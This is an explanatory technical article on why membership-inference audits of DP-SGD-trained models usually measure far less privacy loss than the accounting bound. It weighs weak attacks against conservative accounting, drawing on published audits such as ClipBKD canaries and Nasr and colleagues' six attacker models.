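# Why measured privacy loss is often below the DP-SGD bound: weak attacks or conservative accounting

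## The two numbers being compared

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one record in its input. In machine learning, the computation is training, the output is the trained model, and a record might be one patient's scan or one customer's message. The standard way to train under such a limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise to mask what remains.

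For every DP-SGD run, a program computes a number, epsilon, from the training settings. Epsilon is an upper limit on how much any attack on the model can reveal about a single record, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. Researchers can also estimate epsilon from below by attacking a trained model, trying to tell which records were in its training data, and calculating the smallest epsilon compatible with their success. This measured value is often far below the computed one. The usual explanations are that the attacks miss real leakage or that the computation overstates it.

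### Epsilon and delta

The definition compares two runs of a randomised algorithm M, one on a dataset D and one on a dataset D′ that differs from D in a single record. Two such datasets are neighbours. M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε is epsilon, δ is delta and e is about 2.718. D and D′ can trade places, so the inequality binds in both directions. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, stress that the datasets here are fixed and that the probabilities come only from the algorithm's own randomness. In DP-SGD that means mainly the noise and the random choice of training batches. Nobody can read such a probability off one trained model; to observe it directly, one would have to train again and again on the same data.

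Damien Desfontaines's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the inequality with a survey that asks people whether they have used illegal drugs in the past week. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second coin. A drug user then answers yes with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so the survey satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, an epsilon of about 1.1, and a delta of zero.

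Epsilon is easiest to understand as a limit on how much an output can change an attacker's odds. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing an output equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that output with the record in the data divided by its probability without. Differential privacy with delta at zero caps this ratio at e^ε (*What does ε-differential privacy mean?*). At epsilon = 1 the cap is about 2.7, so an attacker's suspicion that a person is in the data can rise from 50% to at most 73%, or from 10% to at most 23%. At epsilon = 8 the cap is about 2,981, so a suspicion of 10% can rise to 99.7%, and one of 1% to 97%. These limits hold even against an attacker who already knows every other record in the dataset.

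An epsilon of 8 therefore gives a very weak formal guarantee. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call its worst-case implications "dubious", but explain that people use it because stricter privacy lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the best private models they cite reached about 60% accuracy at epsilon = 1. Exceeding 80% required an epsilon of about 8, and models without privacy protection exceed 99%.

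Delta loosens the cap that epsilon puts on privacy loss. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), the paper that gave DP-SGD its present form, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues describe delta as the probability with which the plain epsilon guarantee may fail, and prefer a value below one over the number of records. For 50,000 training images, that means a delta below 0.00002, and 0.00001 is a common choice.

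The definition of a neighbouring dataset is a convention, which NIST, the US standards institute, calls the *unit of privacy* in its glossary. Modi and colleagues use the add/remove convention, under which D′ has one record more or one fewer than D. Dong and colleagues instead swap one record for another. A swap amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same algorithm can have a noticeably larger epsilon under that convention. A measured epsilon is therefore comparable with a computed one only if both use the same convention.

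### One step of DP-SGD, and ten thousand

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, a vector that gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most increase the error on that example. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the average gradient. An unusual example with a very long gradient can determine the direction of a step almost by itself, so a single record can affect the finished model.

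At each training step, DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the update and adds noise to obscure it. The algorithm draws a random batch that includes each record independently with probability q, the sampling rate. It computes a separate gradient for each example and clips any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, keeping its direction. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier, and divides by the expected batch size. It then moves the parameters against this noisy average. Training repeats this process for T steps.

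Because of clipping, one extra record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise in the direction of that shift has standard deviation σC. An attacker who sees the noisy sum and knows every other record in the batch must decide, from one draw, between a bell curve centred on zero and one centred at most 1/σ standard deviations away. At σ = 4 that distance is a quarter of a standard deviation, so a single draw gives very little evidence. Random sampling weakens the evidence further, because at q = 0.01 the record is left out of 99 steps in 100 on average, and the attacker does not know which ones.

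Training takes thousands of steps, though, and each of them leaks a little. The way these losses accumulate over repeated use of the same data is called composition. Desfontaines shows that two releases with independent randomness, each with an epsilon of ε, together have an epsilon of 2ε. The probability of a given pair of outputs is the product of the two outputs' probabilities. Each probability can differ between neighbouring datasets by a factor of at most e^ε, so the product can differ by a factor of at most e^2ε.

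A plain sum greatly overestimates the privacy loss of DP-SGD because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is random. The noise makes the record's presence look more likely at some steps and less likely at others, and much of this cancels over a long run. Abadi and colleagues tracked the moments of this logarithm and proved that, for suitable noise, epsilon grows in proportion to q√T, whereas a plain sum grows with T. A program that does this kind of calculation is called a privacy accountant, and its result is the accounting bound. In their example, with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, the accountant gives an epsilon of about 1.26. The strongest composition theorem of the time gives 9.34 for the same run. Both are valid upper limits, so the older bound overstated the loss by a factor of at least seven.

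The calculation needs only q, σ, T and δ. It does not depend on the content of the data, the model's architecture or the trained model itself, so a run on repetitive images gets the same accounting bound as a run with the same parameters on images that include many rare and identifiable ones. The bound also assumes that the code implements the mathematics correctly. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong noise calibration and faulty sampling among the errors that can invalidate a claimed guarantee.

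### From a guess to an epsilon

The measured privacy loss is based on membership inference, in which an attacker has a trained model and a record and must guess whether the record was in the training data. Models tend to have lower error on examples they were trained on, so a simple attacker guesses "member" when the model's error on the record falls below a threshold.

Two rates measure how well the attacker guesses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. A looser threshold raises both. An attacker who ignores the model and tosses a weighted coin gets equal rates, so only a gap between them is evidence of leakage.

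Dorseuil and colleagues describe how to estimate the rates in the form that the definition of differential privacy requires, using an experiment called an audit. The auditor trains many models on a dataset D and many more on D plus one planted record, called a canary, with fresh randomness each time. The TPR is the share of models trained with the canary for which the attack outputs "member", and the FPR is the same share among models trained without it.

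The step from these rates to an epsilon takes one substitution. Let D contain the record and D′ lack it, and let S be the set of all models that lead the attacker to guess "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the TPR, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the FPR, and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attacker has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is 0.00001. Then (TPR − δ) / FPR is 0.04999 / 0.01, or 4.999, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. No algorithm with a smaller epsilon at this δ could produce these rates, so the true epsilon is at least 1.6. This assumes the rates are exact. Rates estimated from a limited number of models have sampling error, and the result is a certified lower bound only after the auditor has accounted for that error.

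Applying the same argument to the guess "non-member" gives a second lower bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR), where the false negative rate FNR is 1 − TPR. In the example, this bound is ln(0.99 / 0.95), about 0.04. Both bounds hold, so the auditor keeps the larger one.

Both formulas give a large epsilon only when one type of error is rare. At an FPR of 1%, the first formula yields at most ln(100), about 4.6, however many members the attacker finds. For it to yield 8, the TPR must be about 2,981 times the FPR, so the FPR can be at most 0.034%. In the companion formula, the misses must be rare. An attacker with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 0.01% demonstrates an epsilon of ln(0.99 / 0.0001), about 9.2.

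The measured lower limit on ε also depends on the formula used to compute it from the TPR and FPR. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, trained a simple classifier on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, with enough noise for an accounting bound of 10. A loss-based attack reached a TPR of 7.8% at an FPR of 5%. They reported a lower limit of 0.04, using the formula ε ≥ ln((1 − δ) / (1 − advantage)), where the attacker's advantage is TPR minus FPR. For the same rates, the ratio formula gives ln(7.8 / 5), about 0.44, or roughly ten times as much. The advantage formula gives a much lower limit because its derivation replaces the TPR with its largest possible value, 1, which is a poor approximation for an attack that finds 8% of the members. Erlingsson and colleagues call their lower limits loose, but the accounting bound is still more than twenty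 times the limit from the ratio formula.

### The whole curve

A TPR and an FPR describe an attack at one threshold. The trade-off curve covers every FPR, giving the lowest FNR that any attacker can reach at each one. If the output reveals nothing about the record, the curve is the line FNR = 1 − FPR, which random guessing achieves. The further the curve falls below that line, the easier it is to detect the record. Any real attack produces a point on or above the curve.

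An (epsilon, delta) guarantee sets a lower bound on the curve, and at large epsilon that bound is very low. At epsilon = 8 and delta = 0.00001, it allows an attack with false positive and false negative rates of only 0.034% each. Gomez, Kulynych and Kaissis (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that reporting a single pair is misleading because it suggests that highly accurate attacks are possible when a more careful analysis rules them out for most practical algorithms.

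They recommend a measure that Dong and colleagues introduced, Gaussian differential privacy. An algorithm satisfies mu-GDP if detecting a record from its output is at least as hard as deciding, from one draw, whether the draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or from one with mean mu (μ), both with standard deviation 1. The attacker on a single unsampled DP-SGD step faced exactly this problem, with μ = 1/σ. Dong and colleagues also proved a central limit theorem for privacy: as many slightly leaky steps compose, the trade-off curve approaches the Gaussian one. Its equation is

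FNR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. An exact formula links mu to epsilon and delta:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

One value of μ thus corresponds to many (ε, δ) pairs. An algorithm with μ = 1 has an ε of 4.9 at δ = 0.000001, 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, and 3 at δ = 0.0015. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that no absolute criterion determines when δ is negligible, so whoever reports the guarantee can choose a δ that makes ε look smaller.

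The formulas also give the best possible attack performance against an algorithm whose curve is exactly Gaussian. Delta is 0.00001 throughout the table below. AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

| Epsilon | Mu | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUC |
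|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.64 |
| 4.4 | 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 25% | 0.88 |
| 16.7 | 3 | 75% | 0.98 |

Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private, since an attacker can then hold both error rates at 7%. On that scale, an epsilon of 8 lies between borderline and non-private. This is less severe than the 2,981-fold change in odds suggested, because changes that large occur only on very rare outputs. The Gaussian reading is fair for DP-SGD because Gomez and colleagues find that it reproduces the algorithm's whole family of epsilon and delta pairs with virtually no error.

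Auditors also use the Gaussian curve for measurement. The attacker's TPR of 5% and FPR of 1% imply a mu of at least 0.68, which corresponds to an epsilon of 2.8 at δ = 0.00001 if the algorithm's curve is Gaussian. The direct formula gave 1.6, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that the curve is Gaussian. Modi and colleagues use this extrapolation in their main results, but they class it as a heuristic and give cases in which its guarantee fails.

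### Attacks at chance level

The results of ordinary attacks look strange next to the table. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a reproducibility study of eleven private training methods, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) included a small test of membership inference. They trained an image classifier on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images with plain DP-SGD and two improved versions, at epsilons from 0.1 to 8, and ran four published attacks on the trained models. At epsilon = 8, every combination of method and attack gave an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51, while a Gaussian guarantee at that epsilon allows up to 0.88. At epsilon = 0.1, the attacks scored 0.49 or 0.50, so raising the accounting bound eightyfold had no visible effect on the AUC.

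Newer attacks on other kinds of model also do poorly against DP-SGD. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on diffusion models, which generate images, at epsilons of 1, 4 and 10. Without DP-SGD, the attacks found between 10.2% and 22.4% of the members at an FPR of 1%. With it, they found at most 1.8%, which converts to an epsilon of about 0.6, and the AUC stayed between 48.1% and 52.9%. *DIME* concludes that DP-SGD is a complete defence against membership inference on diffusion models, but the failure of five attacks does not show that every other attack would fail.

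An AUC near 0.5 is also weaker evidence of privacy than it appears. An attack that identifies 1% of the members with no false alarms and guesses blindly about the rest has an AUC of 0.505, close to the 50% that *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) equates with "perfect privacy". Yet differential privacy allows a TPR no higher than δ at an FPR of zero, so this attack would refute every finite ε at δ = 0.00001. AUC averages over all records and thresholds, so it can hide the worst cases, which differential privacy is meant to bound. Bao and Bindschaedler limited their attackers to querying the finished model, and they warn that stronger attacks, or attackers with access to the model's internals, might do better.

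Even with exact rates and flawless code, the two numbers can differ. Modi and colleagues define the true epsilon as a maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all possible tests of the output. An accountant computes a proven upper bound on this maximum, and the standard proofs cover an attacker who sees the model after every training step. The true epsilon is below the bound unless some dataset, record and attacker attain it. If the attacker sees only the final model, the true epsilon for that attacker may be lower still. An audit estimates epsilon from below by trying one dataset, a few canaries and a handful of tests, so it finds the maximum only if these include the worst combination. A sharper proof can lower the upper figure and a stronger attack can raise the lower one without any change in the model or its actual leakage. An AUC of 0.50 at an accounting bound of 8 is therefore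 compatible with a true epsilon close to 8 or close to zero.

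## Five places where the gap can arise

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with an accounting bound of 4. Their attack used only the finished model's loss on one randomly chosen image to guess whether that image had been in the training data. In 1,000 trials it reached a TPR of 1.7% at an FPR of 0.2%, which gave a certified lower bound of 0.31, far below the accounting bound. They said this could mean either that the accounting bound is far too pessimistic or that the attack is weak and a stronger one would have come closer to 4.

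The number of trials also contributed to this gap. Applying the ratio formula to the observed rates gives ln(0.01699 / 0.002), about 2.1. But 17 detections in 1,000 trials are compatible with a TPR as low as 1%, and 2 false alarms with an FPR as high as 0.7%. Those values give only about 0.3. Sampling error therefore accounts for roughly half the distance between 4 and 0.31, although the estimate of 2.1 is very rough because it rests on two false alarms.

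### Six values of epsilon

The table separates the possible causes by listing four values between the accounting bound and the certified lower bound. Each value is normally no larger than the one above it, and the last column gives the reason it can be smaller.

| Value | What it measures | Why it can be below the value above |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting bound | The limit that the accountant computes from the training settings | |
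| Full-state epsilon | The true epsilon for worst-case data and an attacker who sees every intermediate model | Accounting slack: the proof may be loose |
| Hidden-state epsilon | The true epsilon for worst-case data and an attacker who sees only the final model | Threat model: the attacker has less information |
| Actual-data epsilon | What the final model can reveal about one plausible record in the actual dataset | Worst-case data: real records may be harder to detect |
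| Attack epsilon | What the chosen attack would show with unlimited runs | Attack quality: a better attack may exist |
| Certified lower bound | What the completed runs support at a stated confidence level | Sampling error: the runs are limited in number |

Most of this order holds because the true epsilon is defined as a maximum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all tests of the output, and a maximum over fewer options cannot be larger. Hiding the intermediate models removes every test that needs them. Fixing the dataset and the target record leaves one pair, and choosing an attack leaves one way of testing the output.

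Accounting slack is the part of the gap that a better proof can remove, as Abadi and colleagues' proof did for their example run. There may be little slack left. With the most powerful attacker they tried, Nasr and colleagues certified a privacy loss of at least 3.6 against a bound of 4, so slack accounts for at most 0.4 in that setting.

The full-state epsilon assumes an attacker who knows much more than just the intermediate models. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), the attacker also knows the batch size and the sum of all the other records' clipped gradients at every step.

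Differential privacy must also hold for every dataset, including one built to expose a record. In an ordinary dataset, the target may resemble thousands of other records, and its gradient may be much shorter than the clipping length. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the simple loss attack did little better than chance. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the images are so alike that adding or removing one barely changes the model.

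A real attacker may also know little about the other records. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, model this with a pool of 2n records from which the trainer draws n at random. The attacker knows the pool but not the draw, so the attacker must compare averages over many possible datasets, which makes the target's effect harder to detect. To separate the effect of this uncertainty from the effect of restricting datasets to the pool, the paper also computes an epsilon for datasets from the same pool and an attacker who knows every other record. Both reductions fall under "worst-case data" in the table.

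### What the attacker can see and change

Authors use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so Modi and colleagues describe threat models along two axes. The first is which models the attacker sees, which includes the intermediate models in a full-state threat model but only the final one in a hidden-state threat model. The second is what kind of canary the attacker can insert. An input-space canary is a real input, such as an image, whose gradient depends on the model. With a gradient-space canary, the attacker chooses the gradient directly. Limiting the attacker to real inputs is part of the threat model, so it belongs to the same step of the chain as hiding the intermediate models.

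- **Public weights.** A company that publishes a trained model and keeps its checkpoints (saved intermediate models) private creates a hidden-state setting. Outsiders can at most slip a record into the training data, so canaries are confined to the input space.
- **API.** Here too the setting is hidden-state and input-space, but the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an API attacker can, and more.
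- **Federated learning.** Many devices or organisations train a shared model by sending gradient updates to a coordinator. A malicious participant can see the intermediate models and send any gradient, which makes the setting full-state and gradient-space. The accountant's assumptions are closest to reality here, although a participant need not know the sum of everyone else's gradients.

Modi and colleagues point out that the trainer can often enforce a threat model by computing all gradients in-house and withholding checkpoints. If the checkpoints later leaked, the protection from withholding them would be lost.

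*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) gives a simple example of how much the attacker's access can matter. Suppose the target record contributes a gradient of length C at the first step only, and the other records' gradients add up to the same constant at every step. An attacker who sees the first update sees a shift of C under noise of standard deviation σC, so μ = 1/σ. An attacker who sees only the final model sees the same shift under the combined noise of all T steps, so μ = 1/(σ√T). With σ = 1, T = 25 and δ = 0.00001, the full-state epsilon is 4.4 and the hidden-state epsilon is about 0.7.

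The result depends on when the record contributes. If it contributes at every step, the shift grows by a factor of T but the noise by only √T, so the final model reveals as much as the whole sequence. Constant gradients are also a special case, and the theory for neural networks is less settled.

A gap that arises at the threat-model step can be blamed on weak attacks or on conservative accounting, depending on which attacker the guarantee is meant to cover. Suppose a company publishes the final model from the one-contribution example, and an excellent audit certifies a value close to 0.7 against an accounting bound of 4.4. Someone who wants the guarantee to survive a leak of the checkpoints will say that the auditor simulated a weak adversary, while someone who trusts the company to keep them secret will say that the accounting is conservative.

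### The explanations as arguments

The weak-attack explanation rests on two premises:

1. The accounting bound is close to the true epsilon for the relevant attacker.
2. The attack in the audit is much worse than the best one available to that attacker.
3. Therefore a better attack would show a value close to the accounting bound, and the low measurement says little about the actual leakage.

The conservative-accounting explanation needs different premises:

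1. The attack in the audit is close to the best one available to the relevant attacker.
2. The auditor made enough runs for sampling error to be small.
3. Therefore the true epsilon for that attacker and that dataset is close to the measured value.
4. The accounting bound is much higher, so it overstates the privacy loss in this deployment.

The weak-attack explanation attributes the gap to attack quality, while the conservative-accounting explanation attributes it to slack in the accounting and the assumption of worst-case data. Either explanation can also include the threat model, depending on which attacker is considered relevant. Sampling error supports neither explanation, but it can easily be mistaken for a weak attack.

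Nasr and colleagues concluded that weak attacks explained the gap, because their strongest attacker came close to the bound. That attacker built the dataset, sent malicious gradients and saw every intermediate model. The researchers also set the learning rate to zero, which kept the noise from disturbing the model. The result is good evidence that the accounting bound is close to the full-state epsilon. But nobody can do these things through an API, so the result does not show that the loss attack missed anything available that way. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose in realistic settings.

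The weakest part of the conservative-accounting argument is its first premise, because an auditor can rarely show that no better attack exists. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) warns that future attacks could easily invalidate a risk assessment based on current ones. It also cites DP-SGD experiments in which epsilons from 100 to a billion were enough to defeat the best attacks for reconstructing training data. An accounting bound that large guarantees almost nothing, so a claim of safety depends entirely on how good the attacks were.

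In the hidden-state setting, Cebere and colleagues find support for both explanations of the gap, weak attacks and conservative accounting. Their stronger attacks raised the measured privacy loss, in some cases up to the accounting bound. In other cases a gap remained, which they attribute at least partly to loose accounting.

### Two small cases

The simplest test of the two arguments is a single Gaussian release. Suppose a program publishes a sum once, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and each record can change the sum by at most 1. The auditor plants a record that changes it by exactly 1, which is the worst case. The output then comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean 1, so μ = 1 and epsilon is 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. This epsilon is exact, so there is no accounting slack. There are no intermediate models to hide, and the best possible attack is to guess "member" when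 the output exceeds a threshold.

An auditor could still report a very low epsilon. Suppose they fix the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the two means, and run the program 1,000 times with the record and 1,000 times without it. Both error rates are about 31%, with 95% upper confidence bounds of about 34%. The ratio formula then gives a certified lower bound of 0.7 on epsilon.

To demonstrate 4.4 with that formula, the auditor needs a threshold of about 4.9. The output exceeds 4.9 in about 5 of every 100,000 runs with the record and 5 of every 10 million without it, so the auditor would need tens of millions of runs. The auditor can certify about 3.5 from the original 2,000 runs by converting the same error rates through the Gaussian curve, which is valid here because the curve is exactly Gaussian.

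The gap of 0.7 comes from the number of runs and the choice of formula. It would be wrong to blame a weak attack or conservative accounting, because there is no better way to score the output and nobody can prove an epsilon below 4.4.

The opposite case is a model that never learns from the planted record. Suppose the accounting bound is 8 and the record's gradient is zero at every step, perhaps because the model already labels it perfectly. Adding the record to a batch then changes nothing, so every intermediate model has the same distribution with or without it. The actual-data epsilon is therefore zero, and an audit that finds no leakage is correct. The accounting may still be tight, because the same bound must cover a record whose gradient has length C whenever the trainer samples it.

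Modi and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. An all-zero input sends no signal through a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, so the hidden layers depend only on constants called biases. The researchers judged an all-zero canary impossible to audit on Purchase-100 and used a random vector instead.

How to classify a poor canary depends on the purpose of the audit. If the auditor wants to know how exposed this particular record is, the low value is the answer, and the gap arises because the bound assumes worst-case data. If the auditor wants to test the accounting bound, the canary was a bad choice, and the gap comes from a weak attack. Many canaries are only moderately poor. Cebere and colleagues found that the gradient of a mislabelled image was smaller at the start of training in a small convolutional network than in a larger residual network, and that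 the gradients of such canaries may not reach the clipping length throughout training. In a single step with σ = 1, a gradient of half the clipping length halves μ and lowers epsilon from 4.4 to 2.

### When the order fails

The accounting bound is above the other values only if the code matches the accountant's assumptions. If the code adds half the intended noise to the sum, for example, the accountant still gives an epsilon of 4.4, but μ is 2 and the true epsilon is 10. A certified lower bound can then exceed the accounting bound, which is how audits expose faulty code.

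The two figures can also use different conventions for neighbouring datasets. In the noisy sum, adding or removing a record moves the total by at most 1, but swapping a contribution of +1 for one of −1 moves it by 2. The epsilon again rises from 4.4 to 10, this time without any error in the code. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) audited trained models by replacing one record with another. They found more leakage than the add/remove bound allows, but the results were consistent with a bound for replacement. Another common mismatch is to shuffle the data into fixed batches but use an accountant that assumes independent random sampling.

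A planted canary can be much easier to detect than any plausible record, so an audit that uses one can report an epsilon above that of the actual data. The result is still a lower bound on the worst-case epsilon. A certified lower bound can also exceed the true value by chance, with a probability limited by its confidence level. Dorseuil and colleagues found that many auditors choose the best threshold on the same scores they use to compute the bound, which makes such errors more frequent than the stated confidence level allows.

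An audit can reveal faulty code only if it is tight enough. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes an audit of a single training run that recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit and detects errors in DP-SGD code that earlier methods missed. At that tightness, the audit shows a violation only when the true epsilon is at least roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times the claimed one. The program with half the intended noise would pass a much looser audit, because a certified value of 0.7 is below both the claimed epsilon of 4.4 and the actual 10.

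## What happens when the attacker is made stronger

If weak attacks explain the gap, a better attack on the same training procedure should yield a higher measured epsilon. An auditor can test this by improving the attack while keeping the noise, sampling rate and number of steps fixed, which also fixes the accounting bound. Four papers did this between 2020 and 2024, and their estimates range from zero to over 90% of the bound. However, the attackers differ in what they can see and change, so a higher estimate can come from a better attack or from a more powerful attacker.

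### 2020: a canary that survives clipping

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) asked whether DP-SGD protects data better than its analysis implies. They based their canaries on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful records to a training set. In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images, here a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the corner, and gives them a wrong label. The trained model then misclassifies other images that carry the pattern. A model that has learned the backdoor should be easy to tell from one that has not.

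Backdoors did badly against DP-SGD, only partly because of the noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the standard backdoor gave a lower bound on privacy loss of at most 0.11 even when the researchers clipped the gradients and added no noise. The accounting bound is infinite without noise, so the attack missed almost all of the privacy loss.

Clipping weakens ordinary poisoning attacks. For example, in logistic regression, a simple classifier, a record's gradient is its input vector multiplied by a number that reflects the model's error on the record. The attacker tries to make that number large, because doubling it halves the number of poisoned records needed. Clipping scales any gradient longer than C down to length C, so beyond that point a larger error no longer helps, though the attacker can still choose the gradient's direction.

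Jagielski and colleagues designed their canary, ClipBKD, around direction. The auditor builds it in four steps:

1. Find the direction in input space along which the ordinary records vary least, using a singular value decomposition of the data.
2. Place the canary along that direction and scale it to about the length of the other records.
3. Give it the label that a model considers least likely, which makes its gradient long.
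4. Insert one, two, four or eight copies into the training data.

The gradients of ordinary records hardly vary along the chosen direction, so even a clipped gradient from the canary stands out. After training, the auditor compares the model's output on the canary with its output on an all-zero input, and guesses "member" if the difference exceeds a threshold. When the trained layers sit on top of a fixed, pre-trained image model, the auditor cannot choose the inputs to those layers directly, so the researchers used gradient descent to search for an image that the pre-trained model maps to that direction.

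Extra copies make the canary easier to detect, but the auditor has to correct for them. With delta at zero, k copies can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε), so the auditor divides the logarithm of the probability ratio by k. If eight copies produce a logarithm of 4, the auditor can certify an epsilon of only 0.5 for one record.

For each setting, the researchers trained 1,000 models to choose the threshold and another 1,000 to estimate the error rates, half of them with the canary. On Purchase-100, with a small neural network and an accounting bound of 4, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46 at 99% confidence, while a loss-based membership inference attack on ordinary records gave 0.04.

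The canary explains only part of that roughly twelvefold difference. The epsilon for the membership inference attack was calculated as ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the attacker's overall accuracy, which gives 0.04 at an accuracy of 51%. Overall accuracy averages over many ordinary records, so an attack that is right about a few of them and guesses on the rest gets an epsilon of almost zero. Part of the gain therefore comes from targeting a single worst-case record and measuring how often the attacker detects it.

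Jagielski and colleagues also concluded that better accounting could not lower the computed epsilon of DP-SGD by as much again as it already had. Better proofs had lowered it more than a thousandfold compared with a naïve sum, and the lower bounds from their attacks were within about a factor of ten of the resulting bound. This argument holds even if the attacks are weak, because no correct proof can give a value below the true epsilon. It does not show how much of the remaining factor of ten is due to weak attacks and how much to conservative accounting.

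The experiments also revealed two influences that the accountant's calculation leaves out. One is the random choice of the model's starting weights. The accounting bound holds for any fixed starting weights, so it is the same whether or not the attacker knows them. On Fashion-MNIST, with an accounting bound of 4 and a clipping length of 1, ClipBKD's estimate was 0.75 when every run began from the same weights. It fell to 0.20 with the usual amount of random variation in the starting weights, and to 0.10 with twice that variation. A trainer who starts from random weights and keeps them secret may therefore get some protection that the accountant does not count, while one who starts from a published model gets none. The effect was much smaller on Purchase-100, where training lasted longer and the starting weights mattered less to the finished model.

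The clipping length C also affects the estimate. With the usual random start on Fashion-MNIST, raising C from 0.5 to 2 raised the estimate from 0.08 to 0.54 at the same accounting bound. All these models reached between 96% and 98% training accuracy, so the difference did not show up in their accuracy.

ClipBKD remained a standard canary. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) compared it with a canary made by adversarial perturbation, which searches for small changes to an input that make the model fail on it. The two performed about equally well against DP-SGD.

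### 2021: six attackers

ClipBKD's auditor sees only the finished model's outputs. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more powers step by step to find out which mattered. They were motivated partly by Carlini and colleagues' argument that language models trained with an epsilon of 100,000 might be safe in practice, although such a value gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

Each of the six attackers consists of two algorithms. A "crafter" prepares two datasets that differ in one example, and a "distinguisher" guesses which one the trainer used.

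| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker plants | Lower bound in one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Loss of the final model | A random ordinary record | 0.31 at a bound of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Static poisoning | Loss of the final model | One adversarial record | Higher than API access on all three datasets |
| Intermediate models | Loss at every step | One adversarial record | 0.25 at a bound of 2 (Purchase) |
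| Adaptive poisoning | Loss at every step | A new record at each step | 0.37 at a bound of 2 (Purchase) |
| Gradient | Weights at every step | A gradient | 0.3 at a bound of 1 |
| Dataset | Weights at every step | A gradient, plus all other data | 3.6 at a bound of 4 |

The examples use different datasets and accounting bounds, so the last column is not a single rising series. The general pattern is that the estimates stayed far below the bound as long as the attacker had to plant real records.

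In static poisoning, the crafter trains several models the same way the trainer does, then modifies a record to increase their average loss on it. Adding this record to the training data changes the model more than adding an ordinary record would. The distinguisher still uses only the final model's loss.

Access to all the intermediate models then helped surprisingly little. The distinguisher took the average or the maximum of the canary's loss over all steps, and did only slightly better than with the final loss alone. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence, but this is too broad, because they had tested only one way of using the sequence. When the crafter could choose a fresh record at every step, access to the intermediate models helped more, and the lower bound on Purchase rose from 0.25 to 0.37. Nasr and colleagues describe this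 ability as the missing key to exploiting the intermediate models.

The gradient attacker no longer needs a record. It finds the parameters that move least in the first steps of training, then writes a pattern of equal positive and negative values into them, with a length of exactly C. The other records hardly affect these parameters, so little besides DP-SGD's noise hides the pattern. The distinguisher looks for the pattern at every later step and multiplies the resulting likelihoods. At an accounting bound of 1, this attack gave a lower bound of about 0.3, and the gap widened at larger accounting bounds.

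The dataset attacker removes the remaining interference from other records' gradients. It labels random inputs with the initial model's predictions, so the model already fits them and they produce almost no gradient. A learning rate of zero keeps the model in that state. Little is left besides the planted gradient and the noise, and the measured lower bound on privacy loss reached 3.6, against a DP-SGD bound of 4.

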